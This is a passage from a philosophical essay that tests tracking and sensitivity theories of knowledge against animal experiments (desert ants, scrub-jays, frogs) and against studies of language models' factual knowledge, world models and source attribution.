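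If the ant walks 8 metres east and 6 metres north from its nest, the nest is 10 metres away, 8 metres west and 6 metres south. The ant gets directions from the sky and distances from its own steps.

In *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, Bollig, Freire and colleagues (2026) caught ants at a feeder 10 metres from their nest and released them about 100 metres away. The ants walked the 10 metres that would have taken them home from the feeder. Those left alone then searched for the nest around where it would have been.

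These ants may have been too far away to smell the real nest. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, therefore released ants half a metre downwind of their own nest. The nest gives off a plume of carbon dioxide, which ants normally follow to the entrance. Of the ants that had already walked their whole stored distance, 97% followed the plume straight away. But over 90% of those that still had 10 metres to go ignored it and walked away from home. Ignoring the plume makes sense because other colonies' nests also give off carbon dioxide, and their residents attack strangers.

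Even the distance an ant walks depends on a proxy cue. Biologists glued pig bristles to some ants' legs at a feeder 10 metres from the nest, and on these stilts the ants walked about 15 metres before searching for the nest. Ants with shortened legs stopped after less than 7 metres. Ants that had also walked out on the stilts stopped in about the right place. *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis* (Andel and Wehner, 2004) describes another experiment, in which ants were made to repeat the familiar walk from feeder to nest even after they had arrived. Their running total kept changing on every walk, and they eventually ran away from the nest.

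A displaced ant does not know where its nest is, since it goes to the wrong place. But like Flint's test, which moves an agent just before it acts, these experiments mostly intervene after the ant has got its information, so they do not show that an undisturbed ant lacks knowledge. If an undisturbed ant's nest had been 12 metres from the feeder, the ant would have walked 12 metres home. Such an ant can be said to know how far away its nest is and in which direction, just as Fido can know where his bone is even though he would be wrong if a neighbour had moved it. The experiments do rule out that the ant's walk home depends on recognising the nest, or on a map that would let it work out where it is after being moved.

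The stored vector doesn't rigidly control the ant, either. Spehr and his co-authors also tested ants that had finished their walk home without finding the nest, then wandered 10 metres away while searching. Their vector was as long as that of the ants that ignored the plume, but 70% of them followed the plume into the nest.

### Jays that remember what they hid

Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (Clayton and Dickinson, 1998) relies on the birds' preference for fresh wax worms over peanuts. The worms rot but the peanuts keep, so a jay should go for the worms only if it hid them recently.

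The birds stored one food on one side of a sand tray and, 120 hours later, the other food on the other side. They could search the tray four hours after that. One group, called Degrade, had learned in earlier trials that old worms are rotten. For another, called Replenish, the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. Before the final tests, the experimenters removed all the food and changed the sand so that the birds could not use sight or smell to choose where to search.

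| Stored 124 hours before | Stored 4 hours before | Degrade group looked first for | Replenish group looked first for |
|---|---|---|---|
| peanuts | worms | worms (80% of birds) | worms (all) |
| worms | peanuts | peanuts (all) | worms (all) |

The Degrade group's choices can't be due to smell or to a habit of searching a particular place, since every trial used a new tray. The birds also didn't simply forget worms faster than peanuts, because the Replenish group still searched for old worms. But the numbers are small, and the Degrade result comes from only five of the group's eight birds because the other three had not stored both foods.

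The Degrade group's results in the table also fit a simpler rule, "look where you hid food most recently". The birds' earlier training makes this unlikely, because in those trials they stored both foods one straight after the other, and the trials differed in whether the birds then waited 4 hours or 124.

It is harder to rule out that the jays went by how faint their memories were. A jay might have learned that worms it remembers only faintly taste bad. Faintness would then be a proxy cue for time, as the number of strides is for distance in the ant. The Replenish group's choices show that a faint memory does not by itself put birds off worms, but the Degrade group could still have used faintness as a sign that the worms had gone bad. In 2008, William Roberts and his colleagues found that rats in a maze could use how long ago they had found food, but not when they had found it. Experimenters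 have since replicated the jays' choices, but a jay that remembers how long ago it hid something need not remember the occasion. Clayton and Dickinson call the memory only "episodic-like", because human episodic memory involves an awareness of oneself in the past, and behaviour without language gives no obvious sign of this.

The jays can be said to know where they hid each food and roughly how long ago, or at least whether it was recently. It is less clear that they know the worms have rotted. In California's Central Valley, temperatures range from below 10°C to above 40°C, so hidden food spoils at very different rates. A jay that relied only on time would sometimes pass over good worms.

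### Fake barns and the choice of range

In all four cases, what the animal knows seems to depend on which situations we consider. Hans gets the number right as long as the questioner knows it, and the ant finds its nest as long as nobody picks it up. Alvin Goldman's 1976 fake-barn example raises the same problem for people. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn in good light. The barn is real, but the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road, and Henry doesn't know this. Goldman thought that Henry does not know it is a barn, although he would have known if there had been no façades around.

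Brandom asks how large an area counts when we judge whether Henry is reliable. Suppose the county contains 1 barn and 99 façades, so someone who takes everything that looks like a barn to be one is right 1% of the time. The rest of the state contains 9,999 barns and 1 façade, which raises the figure to 99% for the whole state. The rest of the country contains 990,000 façades and no barns, which lowers it to 1% for the whole country. Henry, the barn and the light are the same throughout. Brandom concludes that nothing in nature makes any of these areas the right one. Someone who calls Henry reliable has to choose an area, and the choice depends on what they want to rely on him for.

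This is a serious objection to a reliabilist who judges Henry by his success rate. A defender of tracking doesn't need that rate, because tracking depends on what would have been in the field if the barn had not been there. If the farmer would have put up a façade, Henry would still have believed that there was a barn, so he does not know. If the farmer would have left the field empty, Henry would not have believed it, so his belief is sensitive, however many façades there are in other fields, near or far.

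The second verdict is awkward, because Henry still seems lucky to have looked at this field rather than the next. The answer also relies on judgements about which situations are nearest, and even Lewis thought these were vague. But it leaves less to the person ascribing knowledge, because what the farmer would have done is a fact about the farmer and does not depend on which proposition that person is interested in.

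For animals, a defender can also appeal to their normal habitat. Most frogs never have pellets fired at them and most ants are never carried across a salt pan, so we might set those situations aside without considering what anyone wants to use the frog or the ant for. This works fairly well for the ant but less well for the pond frogs that Sugiura and Hayashi studied, because some of the things that fool them live in the same grassland. Of the 24 frogs offered young assassin bugs, 22 attacked and 15 of those let go. The young bugs hatch between June and August, so none are present in April. A frog's success rate at catching food could therefore differ between April and July, or between one meadow and the next, and we cannot determine from biology whether its normal habitat is this meadow in July or every meadow all year round.

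Considering the nearest situations gives a more definite answer, but the answer depends on the exact proposition. Suppose a frog snaps at a fly in July. If there had been no food in front of it, there would probably have been only grass, and the frog would not have snapped. So it meets the sensitivity condition for "there is food in front of me". But if the moving thing had not been food, it might well have been a young assassin bug, and the frog would have snapped anyway. So it fails the condition for "that moving thing is food". Since the moving thing is the only food there, it is hard to believe that the frog knows the first proposition but not the second.

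## Knowledge that the test seems to miss

The frog's problem also arises for people. A person's belief can be sensitive while another that plainly follows from it is not, and then the person seems to know the first thing but not the second.

### The red barn

Saul Kripke illustrated this problem with a variation on the fake barn case. Henry is looking at a real red barn. If the farmer had not built it, he would have put up a façade, and the façade would have been white, because red paint does not stick to papier-mâché. Henry would then have believed that the field contained a barn, but not that it contained a red one. So his belief that there is a red barn is sensitive, but his belief that there is a barn is not. On Nozick's conditions, he knows that the field contains a red barn but not that it contains a barn.

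This breaks the principle of closure, which says that whoever knows p, and correctly infers q from it, knows q. Nozick was willing to give closure up. On his account, he knows that he is sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, but he does not know that he isn't floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri and being fed that belief, even though the second follows from the first. If he were not on the chair, he would be standing up or in a neighbouring town and would not think he was sitting there, but if he were in the tank, he would still think he was on the chair. He counted this as a merit of his account because it explains why sceptics are hard to answer. They are right that we cannot know we are not in the tank, but wrong to conclude that we do not know where we are sitting.

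Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, compares knowing with regretting. Tom regrets drinking three martinis but doesn't regret drinking something, though he knows that the first implies the second. Similarly, Dretske argues, a zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it is not a cleverly painted mule. He admits that "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat" sounds ridiculous. But so does "the refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it", which is true if the things are gas molecules. He would keep closure for "lightweight" implications, such as from "there are cookies in the jar" to "the jar isn't empty", and drop it for "heavyweight" ones, such as the existence of a physical world.

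Kripke's case is awkward because the inference from "red barn" to "barn" is about as simple as an inference can be. It is a bigger problem for Nozick than for Dretske, whose account depends on Henry's reason for his belief. If his reason is that the thing looks like a red barn, it would not look that way unless there were a barn, so Henry can know both that it is a red barn and that it is a barn.

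John Hawthorne argued that giving up closure has worse consequences than it seems to. "That is a zebra" and "that is a zebra and not a disguised mule" are true in exactly the same circumstances. Anyone who knows the first should be able to work out the second, and anyone who knows the second surely knows each half of it. The chapter *Sensitivity* in *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge* offers a way to resist this argument. Someone might believe "I have a headache and I have all my limbs" only because their head hurts. If this had been false, it would have been because they had no headache, and they would not have believed it. The belief is therefore sensitive, but it is obviously not knowledge, so the chapter requires each half of such a belief to be sensitive. The visitor then does not know that the animal is a zebra and not a disguised mule, because the second half fails. As a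 result, she can know that it is a zebra without being in a position to know the longer claim, even though she can see that the two are equivalent.

For most animals, this hardly matters. A swallow that nests in anything barn-shaped would also fly to the white façade, so it fails the test for both "barn" and "red barn". We reach different verdicts about the frog only because we describe a single snap in two ways. The frog does not infer one description from the other, so we don't have to explain why its knowledge failed to carry over. The dog that sniffs one branch of a fork and runs down the other would be an exception, if it really reasons.

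Suppose an AI agent is looking for a final report in a folder where drafts look just like final reports, except that only final reports are signed. It finds a signed one. If that report had not been there, an unsigned draft would have been, and the agent would have mistaken the draft for a final report. By Nozick's conditions, the agent knows that the folder holds a signed final report but not that it holds a final report. If the user asks only whether the final report is in the folder and the agent says yes, it is asserting something it doesn't know, even though it could deduce it in one step from something it does know. That is hard to accept. And because AI agents constantly draw conclusions from earlier conclusions, a defender of Nozick would have to test each conclusion separately.

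### Rubbish chutes and buried nuts

Predictions cause a different difficulty. In Ernest Sosa's example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish into the chute of his apartment building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. He knows that the chute has never failed, so he seems to know where the bag is. But if the bag were not in the basement, it would have snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still believe that it had arrived. Jonathan Vogel has given similar cases.

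A squirrel that buries a nut under an oak in October and digs there in January is a similar case. Suppose that buried nuts in this wood almost never disappear. If the nut were gone, the squirrel would still have dug under the oak. So the squirrel fails the sensitivity condition, whether we apply it to the squirrel's beliefs or its behaviour.

This case can be answered in the same way as Fido's moved bone. If the squirrel had buried the nut by the wall, it would have dug by the wall. Some philosophers defend Ernie similarly. If the bag were not in the basement, the most likely explanation is that he was too busy to drop it or the chute was closed for repairs, so he would not believe it was there. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, objects that we must hold Ernie's method fixed, and that it includes seeing the bag go in. Suppose we instead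 ask only whether, in the nearest situation where the bag is elsewhere, he would believe by his actual method that it had arrived. Ernie then passes, but so does a grandmother whose eyes are too weak to tell a sick boy from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, she would hear the family's lie rather than look at him, so she would not be wrong *by looking*. Zhao concludes that neither way of mentioning the method gets every case right.

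A defender can answer that Zhao has described Ernie's method too narrowly. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (2020), points out that if the grandmother's method is "watching Grandson zip around", then Grandson zips around in every situation we are allowed to consider, and no belief formed that way can be sensitive. A method should be able to give either answer, as "remembering whether I dropped the bag" and "remembering where I buried the nut" can. Looking can too, and we can test the grandmother's looking by showing her a sick boy.

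Another of Barrington's cases is harder to answer. An official authorises a bomb that wipes out an entire country, and believes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Nobody knows it, but a person could have survived by standing on their head, wrapped in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, while humming the birthday song. Frank happening to do this would be a smaller change from what actually happened than the bomb never falling. So in the nearest situation where Frank is alive, the official still thinks he is dead, and so his belief fails the test. We could insist on considering the earlier change, in which no bomb fell, but then we would be choosing the situation ourselves rather than by how similar it is to what actually happened.

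Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush accept that Ernie does not know the bag is in the basement, and say he knows only that it is very probably there. Zhao finds this implausible, because we ordinarily take ourselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will.

### A theorem that could not have been false

Sensitivity concerns what someone would believe if p were false, but 7 + 5 = 12 could not have been false. Under the usual rule for counterfactuals, a statement with an impossible if-clause is automatically true, because there are no worlds in which it could fail. Every belief in a mathematical truth therefore passes the sensitivity test, even if it is a guess. In *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, for example, Bobby believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because Granny says so, and Granny is guessing.

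Nozick has to rely on adherence. Granny could easily have guessed 11, and then Bobby would not have believed that 7 + 5 = 12, so he does not know it. But suppose that Granny answers "12" to every sum. Bobby would then have the belief in all the nearby situations and meet all four conditions without knowing anything about addition. Granny is like the dog that always digs on the left, and we can show that her answer doesn't depend on the sum in a similar way, by asking her for 7 + 6.

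Another approach includes impossible worlds in the comparison, so that we can ask what Bobby would believe in a world where the sum came to something else. Melchior (2020), in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, argues that sensitivity gives the right results under Daniel Nolan's theory of such worlds. It is less clear how anyone could test this on an animal or a machine.

A machine that proves theorems makes the question practical. Suppose an AI system searches for several days and finds a proof of a famous conjecture. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepts it, and human experts read and understand it.

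To test adherence, we could run the system a hundred times from scratch, with different random choices in its search, and count how often it accepts the conjecture. Suppose it found a proof in five runs and stopped without one in the rest. If its method is the whole search, adherence fails. Denying it knowledge for that reason seems too harsh, since a mathematician who has one lucky idea in her life still knows the theorem it led her to. Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity* summarises Steven Luper's argument that a method can give knowledge even if it sometimes misses the truth.

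We can more reasonably treat checking the finished proof as the method. A system that accepted this proof in nearly every run would then meet the condition, but so would a system that accepted any proof. We should therefore also give the system faulty proofs that Lean would reject, including proofs of false statements that closely resemble the conjecture.

Whether the system knows the theorem therefore depends partly on who checked the proof. If the system used a checker during its run, and would have kept searching had the proof failed, then whether it accepted the theorem depended on whether the proof was correct. On the tracking view, it should count as having known the theorem. If only people used the checker, afterwards, we would have to find out how often the system accepts bad proofs before deciding whether it knew. A fresh copy of the same model that has never seen the proof may not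 know the theorem. The experts who followed the proof know it, and so does someone who has read only that Lean accepted it, much as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge. The tracking view allows that the system can know it too, but a follower of Brandom would disagree, because the system has not taken responsibility for anything.

### Facts that nobody uses

The squirrel may find enough food elsewhere and never dig up the nut under the oak. If knowledge required actual behaviour, the squirrel would never have known where the nut was, and the crew of the sinking ship would never have known the coast they had mapped. We should ask what the squirrel would have done if it had been hungry, as with the full dog on the porch. The scrub-jays that chose between worms and peanuts presumably knew where their food was before they got the tray back.

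We need to limit which possible behaviour counts, however, because almost anything could use a fact if we changed it enough. A go-kart could use its recordings if somebody built it a better steering program. A natural limit is to imagine adding only a motive and an opportunity, which would not help a squirrel that has forgotten the place.

The limit is harder to apply to a language model that gives the right answer only after further training. The training might have supplied the fact, or only taught the model to use a fact it had already stored. To test this, we could train the model on other questions. If it then answered this one correctly, and nothing in the new material revealed the answer, that would be evidence that it had already stored the fact.

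### Tracking by the wrong route

Several of Barrington's thirteen counterexamples instead involve tracking but apparently no knowledge. In one, a patient insists on a medical test that overwhelming evidence has discredited. By an incredible series of coincidences, the evidence is misleading and the test is extremely accurate. The patient's belief in the result tracks the disease, but it seems too lucky to be knowledge. Barrington grants that this may not persuade an externalist. The case also gives little reason to deny that a dog knows what it smells, since the dog has usually seen no evidence that its nose is unreliable. It applies better to a chatbot that relies on a source after reading good reasons to distrust it.

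The case most relevant to behaviour involves a deaf cat owner who is frightened by lightning and assumes that everyone is. When lightning flashes nearby, the owner believes that the cat, Whiskers, is about to get scared. Whiskers does get scared, but by the thunder, which the owner is unaware of. Since there is no thunder without lightning, the belief tracks the truth. Yet to keep Whiskers calm, the owner would draw the curtains, which would do nothing about the noise. Here the behavioural version does better than Nozick's, because drawing the curtains does not suit the fact. But if the owner picked Whiskers up instead, the mistake would not show, so we would have to consider many things the owner might do, as Bennett's requirement of flexibility suggests.

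### Three repairs

Many critics, like Williamson, replace sensitivity with safety, which requires the belief to be true in all, or nearly all, the close worlds in which the subject holds it. Sensitivity depends on the nearest world where p is false, however remote that is, while safety depends only on close worlds. For example, Barrington is confident that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he took the hemlock. This belief is insensitive, because Barrington would still hold it in the worlds where Socrates was thinking about the PlayStation, but it is safe, because those worlds are extremely remote. Ernie's belief is also safe if the chute could not easily have jammed, and the squirrel's is safe if other animals rarely steal nuts. But mathematics is as much of a problem as before, because no belief in a true theorem could have been false. Defenders of safety such as Duncan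 Pritchard therefore also consider whether the same method could easily have led to false beliefs in other propositions.

Safety can easily be restated for behaviour as the condition that p is true in nearby situations where the animal acts as if p. But then it no longer requires the behaviour to depend on the fact. Suppose that Rex always digs near the bush, and his owner would never bury a bone anywhere else. Rex meets the condition because he could not easily go wrong, although he would dig in the same place wherever the bone was. A thermostat with its switch stuck closed would also meet it in a hut that is always cold. Safety alone therefore cannot preserve the idea behind the tracking argument.

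Roush's conditional probabilities keep the dependence. Applied to behaviour, they require that an animal be very likely to act as if p when p is true, and very unlikely to when p is false. This requirement carries over well from belief to behaviour, since we can count successes and failures. But we must decide which situations to count. Suppose a squirrel has buried nuts in 100 of a wood's 1,000 possible places, and thieves have emptied 10 of them. Of the 910 places without a nut, the squirrel ignores the 900 where it never buried any, or about 99%. If we count only the places where it buried nuts, it ignores none of the 10 empty ones.

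To save closure, Roush adds that people can also know what they infer from facts they track, even if they do not track the conclusion. Becker and Black object that small risks of error add up along a chain of inferences. If each of a hundred steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all of them are right only 37% of the time. Roush's later view allows a conclusion to be at most one step away from something the subject tracks. This limit would rarely matter for a squirrel, but it is severe for an AI agent. For logic, she asks whether a subject's beliefs respond to one another. One could therefore also test a system that has proved a theorem by persuading it that one of the lemmas is false and seeing whether it stops relying on the proof.

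Adams and his co-authors require the subject's reasons, rather than the belief, to be sensitive. Jimmy sees a zebra at the London zoo and infers that it is not a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, although he could not tell the two apart. They say he knows this, because his reason is that the animal is a zebra, and it would not be a zebra if it were a zonkey. This seems to make such knowledge too easy to get, but they reply that Jimmy still lacks "contrastive" knowledge that the animal is a zebra rather than a zonkey. For that, he would need an experience he would not have if he were looking at a zonkey.

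Under their repair, the agent with the folder also counts as knowing that it has found a final report, because the signature would not be there unless the report were final. But this holds only if the agent relied on the signature. Someone who saw only which file the agent opened could not tell whether it did. To find out, they would have to remove the signature from a copy of the file and run the agent again.

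## Whether a language model's answers depend on the world or on text about it

We can remove the signature from a file and run an agent again, but we can't change most facts, such as the location of Kew Gardens. For those, we have to work out what people would have written if the fact had been different, and what a chatbot would then have answered, and test what we can of that reasoning by experiment.

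### The mayor who resigned

Suppose Lee beat Novak in a town's election for mayor, the newspapers reported it, and a developer then trained a language model on text that included their reports. When asked who the mayor is, the model answers "Lee". If Novak had won, the newspapers would have named Novak, and so would the model. Its answer therefore passes the test of behavioural sensitivity, even though the model's only contact with the town is through text.

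This dependence can fail. If Lee was already the mayor before the election, years of older articles also name Lee, and a model trained shortly after a win for Novak might still have answered "Lee". Its answer would then be right but insensitive. Adherence fails if the result appeared on only one web page, which the developer could easily have left out of the training data. A model does better with the mayor of a large city, because many people write about every change of office there.

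Suppose that Lee resigns a month after the training text ends. The model still answers "Lee", which is now false, so it doesn't know who the mayor is. As with the secretly moved bone, this late change does not show that the model never knew. But the model keeps knowing a fact after the text ends only if the fact was unlikely to change in the meantime. Kew Gardens will probably stay where it is for the next ten years, but a mayor can lose office at any election, so the model may stop knowing that Lee is the mayor well before Lee resigns. It can still know that Lee was the mayor when the text was written.

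Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about events after its training text ended. It declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that the events were too recent.

A sailor who read about the election and then spent six months at sea is in much the same position as the model. People learn most of what they know about distant towns from what others say or write, which philosophers call testimony. If the model can't know who won because its information came through text, neither can the sailor. On the tracking view, both cases depend on whether the report would have been different if the result had been. But the sailor knows roughly how long he has been away and can ask for news when he lands. A plain language model has no clock, so it can't tell whether a week or five years have passed since its training unless the prompt contains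 the date.

A chatbot that can search the web can read the council's current page, so its answer can change on the day Lee resigns if someone updates the page. A model that receives live camera images of the gates of Kew Gardens can tell whether they are open, even if nobody has written about them.

### When the text is wrong

The truth and the text usually agree, so a model's true answers don't show which one it follows. One way to find cases where they differ is to ask about common misconceptions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which language models repeated falsehoods common among people.

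Krestnikov's own experiment controlled how often the truth appeared. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured

P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all the possible wrong solutions).

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) scored 59.0% when the errors were random. It scored 48.8% when the errors for each type of problem followed one consistent false rule, falling below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. A more common measure is how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. The model scored 87.4% on this measure when the errors were random, but that figure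 is misleading because a model that only copied frequencies would also spread its probability over many wrong solutions, leaving little for each.

The model therefore had a modest preference for truth over scattered errors and none over a consistent falsehood. But three smaller models showed no preference for truth even over random errors, and a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem left the correct solution with 55.6%. These models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment suggests that when the text contradicts itself, it matters a lot how the false statements are organised. This is worrying for topics on which many people repeat the same mistake.

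Slocum and his co-authors changed the training text of a much larger model, Llama. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, by training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that supported the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model repeated most of the claims, used them in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them when a second model argued against them over four turns of conversation.

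Cakes still baked at 350°F, so the model's answers about them depended on the text. Its other answers could depend on the world, just as drivers can know how much fuel they have even though someone could tamper with the gauge. But the example shows that the quality of the model's knowledge depends on how closely the text follows the facts.

Blatant falsehoods were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. If gravity really followed an inverse cube law, almost everything people had written about physics and astronomy would have been different, but the researchers added only a small amount of text to what the model had already learned. A fact connected to many others is therefore harder to override with a few false documents than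 an isolated fact, such as the name of a mayor.

### Rewording, reversing and insisting

The easiest way to test adherence is to reword the question. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Whether the model knows the capital again depends on how narrowly we describe its method. If the method is completing the first sentence, the model may pass the test every time, but that seems a poor reason to say it knows the capital.

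Fierro and her co-authors also consider whether knowing a fact requires getting related facts right. The strictest definition they discuss requires the model to believe everything that follows logically from the fact, which no person does. A looser one requires it to believe only the relevant consequences. They ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. It probably can, since players sometimes live elsewhere. A better test would be whether it knows that he plays football in the United States.

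In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about where three people are sitting to test language models for consistency. Two different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible, and a model that keeps track of the arrangements should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled all the seats, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Its perfect score on the puzzles did not reveal this inconsistency. Newer models may well do better.

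Reversing a question is a harder test than rewording it. Suppose the training text often says that the town's mayor is Lee but never names Lee before the office. A network could learn to complete such sentences without learning to answer "What office does Lee hold?" People have similar trouble with foreign vocabulary they have learned in only one direction. A wrong answer to the reversed question therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't know who the mayor is, but right answers in both directions are some evidence that the model uses the same stored information for both.

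We can also keep the question the same and challenge the model's answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) does this with prompts that range from asking whether a false answer could be correct to claiming that a trusted reference confirms it. If a model gives up a true answer because someone insists, adherence seems to fail, since the fact has not changed. But we would not want a model to ignore a user who tells it that Lee has resigned. It should respond to what people say to the extent that it is likely to be true.

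### One cause behind many answers

A network that correctly answers reworded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is could have stored a separate response to each wording, or it could have one component that helps produce all of those answers. Budding adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's view that tacit knowledge requires a "causal common factor" behind answers that are related in meaning, so only a network of the second kind has tacit knowledge of the tower's location.

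Two such networks might give the same answers, so we have to interfere with them to tell them apart. Changing the common component should change every answer about the tower's location but not those about the Brandenburg Gate. In the network that has memorised each sentence, changing one stored response should change only one answer.

Davies himself thought that ordinary neural networks could not have tacit knowledge. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single feature of the input could direct both phrases to the same component. Budding replies that the representations need only be similar, and that language models give similar representations to words with similar meanings.

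Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and his colleagues altered some of a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. Most of its answers to differently worded questions about the tower also changed, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. When the researchers changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because other researchers found that they could change a fact just as well by altering parts of the network where it did not seem to be stored.

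Slocum and colleagues tried a newer method of this kind on Llama, and it mostly failed to make the model use the false claims in related tasks. This is a further reason for caution. However, they had to break detailed stories into single sentences to apply the method, so the failure may be due to the method rather than the absence of a common cause.

A common cause of a model's answers is not enough for knowledge in the tracking sense. The answers that Meng's altered model gives about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause, but they are false. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Sensitivity does not require a common cause either, because if the tower had been in Lyon, every sentence that the memorising network stored would have mentioned Lyon. But the tracking argument needs a state of taking the tower to be in Paris, and a common cause is a much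 better candidate for that state than thousands of unconnected responses.

### Game boards and street maps

In some small worlds, such as board games, researchers can test whether a network represents the state of the whole world and not just a single fact. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, simple programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

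Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. For example, language models got worse at matching verbs to subjects after researchers erased the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Li and his colleagues changed Othello-GPT's internal activity in this way, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

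It is less clear that such networks rely on the whole board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting a legal move does not require telling such boards apart, so the networks may have been tracking which moves were legal rather than where the pieces were.

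Vafa had earlier found what looked like a more serious failure with taxi routes. He and his colleagues trained networks on the turns that a taxi might take through Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections. The turn that the best network, trained on random routes, ranked highest was almost always legal, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. When they replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only about half of its routes were valid.

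In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. They could identify nearly all of Manhattan's intersections in its internal activity. They also replaced the taxi's encoded position with another intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 200 trials, the network chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never when they left the position unchanged.

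The network went wrong mainly because it lost track of which intersection it was at. When it was still far from the destination on a long journey, its signal for the current intersection grew weak and signals for other intersections interfered. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the proportion of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network was a little like a desert ant that has a good record of its journey but is wrong about where it is starting from, because biologists have carried it across a salt pan. The network's bad routes were therefore poor evidence that it had no map.

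This doesn't show that all of the taxi networks have maps. In one trained only on shortest routes, Beckmann and his co-authors could reliably identify just 12.7% of the intersections, although it was very good at finding shortest routes. Each network therefore has to be checked separately for a map.

These experiments also used no false text. Every route in the taxi data followed real streets, so the data could not distinguish a network that followed the text from one that followed the streets. The experiments show that a network can build a model of a world from sequences that are true of it, but not what it would do if half of the drivers had reported false routes.

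### The right orbit and the wrong force

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has discovered why they move as they do. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where the planets would be were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

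F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that matched them in five samples of solar systems and found five different ones, all wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which does not mention the distance at all.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training. When their network was given 100 earlier positions, probes could recover the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force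 less well. When it was given only the last two positions, the force was easier to recover than the ellipse. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, so accuracy did not indicate which network represented the force.

This matters for the tracking argument because all of these predictions depend on the law of gravity. If gravity had followed another law, the training orbits would have been different, and so would the predictions. But this doesn't show that the network takes Newton's law to be true, since the path of a thrown ball also depends on gravity, and a ball knows nothing. We can say that Vafa's network knew where a planet would be next, but to say it knew the law, we would need to see behaviour that fits the law in particular, such as predicting forces correctly.

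### Whether the answer came from the page

A chatbot that searches the web for the name of a town's mayor may find the current page and still answer from its training. If both sources name Lee, a reader can't tell from the answer alone which one the chatbot used. The source matters to what the chatbot knows, because only an answer that comes from the page would have changed if Lee had resigned yesterday.

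Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model's answer came from its training or from the text it was given. They had three fairly small language models complete Wikipedia passages with a name. If a model could already recall the name, the researchers removed it from the passage, so the model had to rely on its training. Otherwise, they left it in, so the model had to rely on the passage. The best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at identifying the source from the model's internal activity, while programs that saw only the text scored about 0.65.

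When a model could have answered from either the passage or its training, the probes attributed 87.1% of its answers to the passage. That is encouraging for chatbots that search, provided the page is accurate. Using the wrong source made errors more likely, by up to about 70% when a model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its training.

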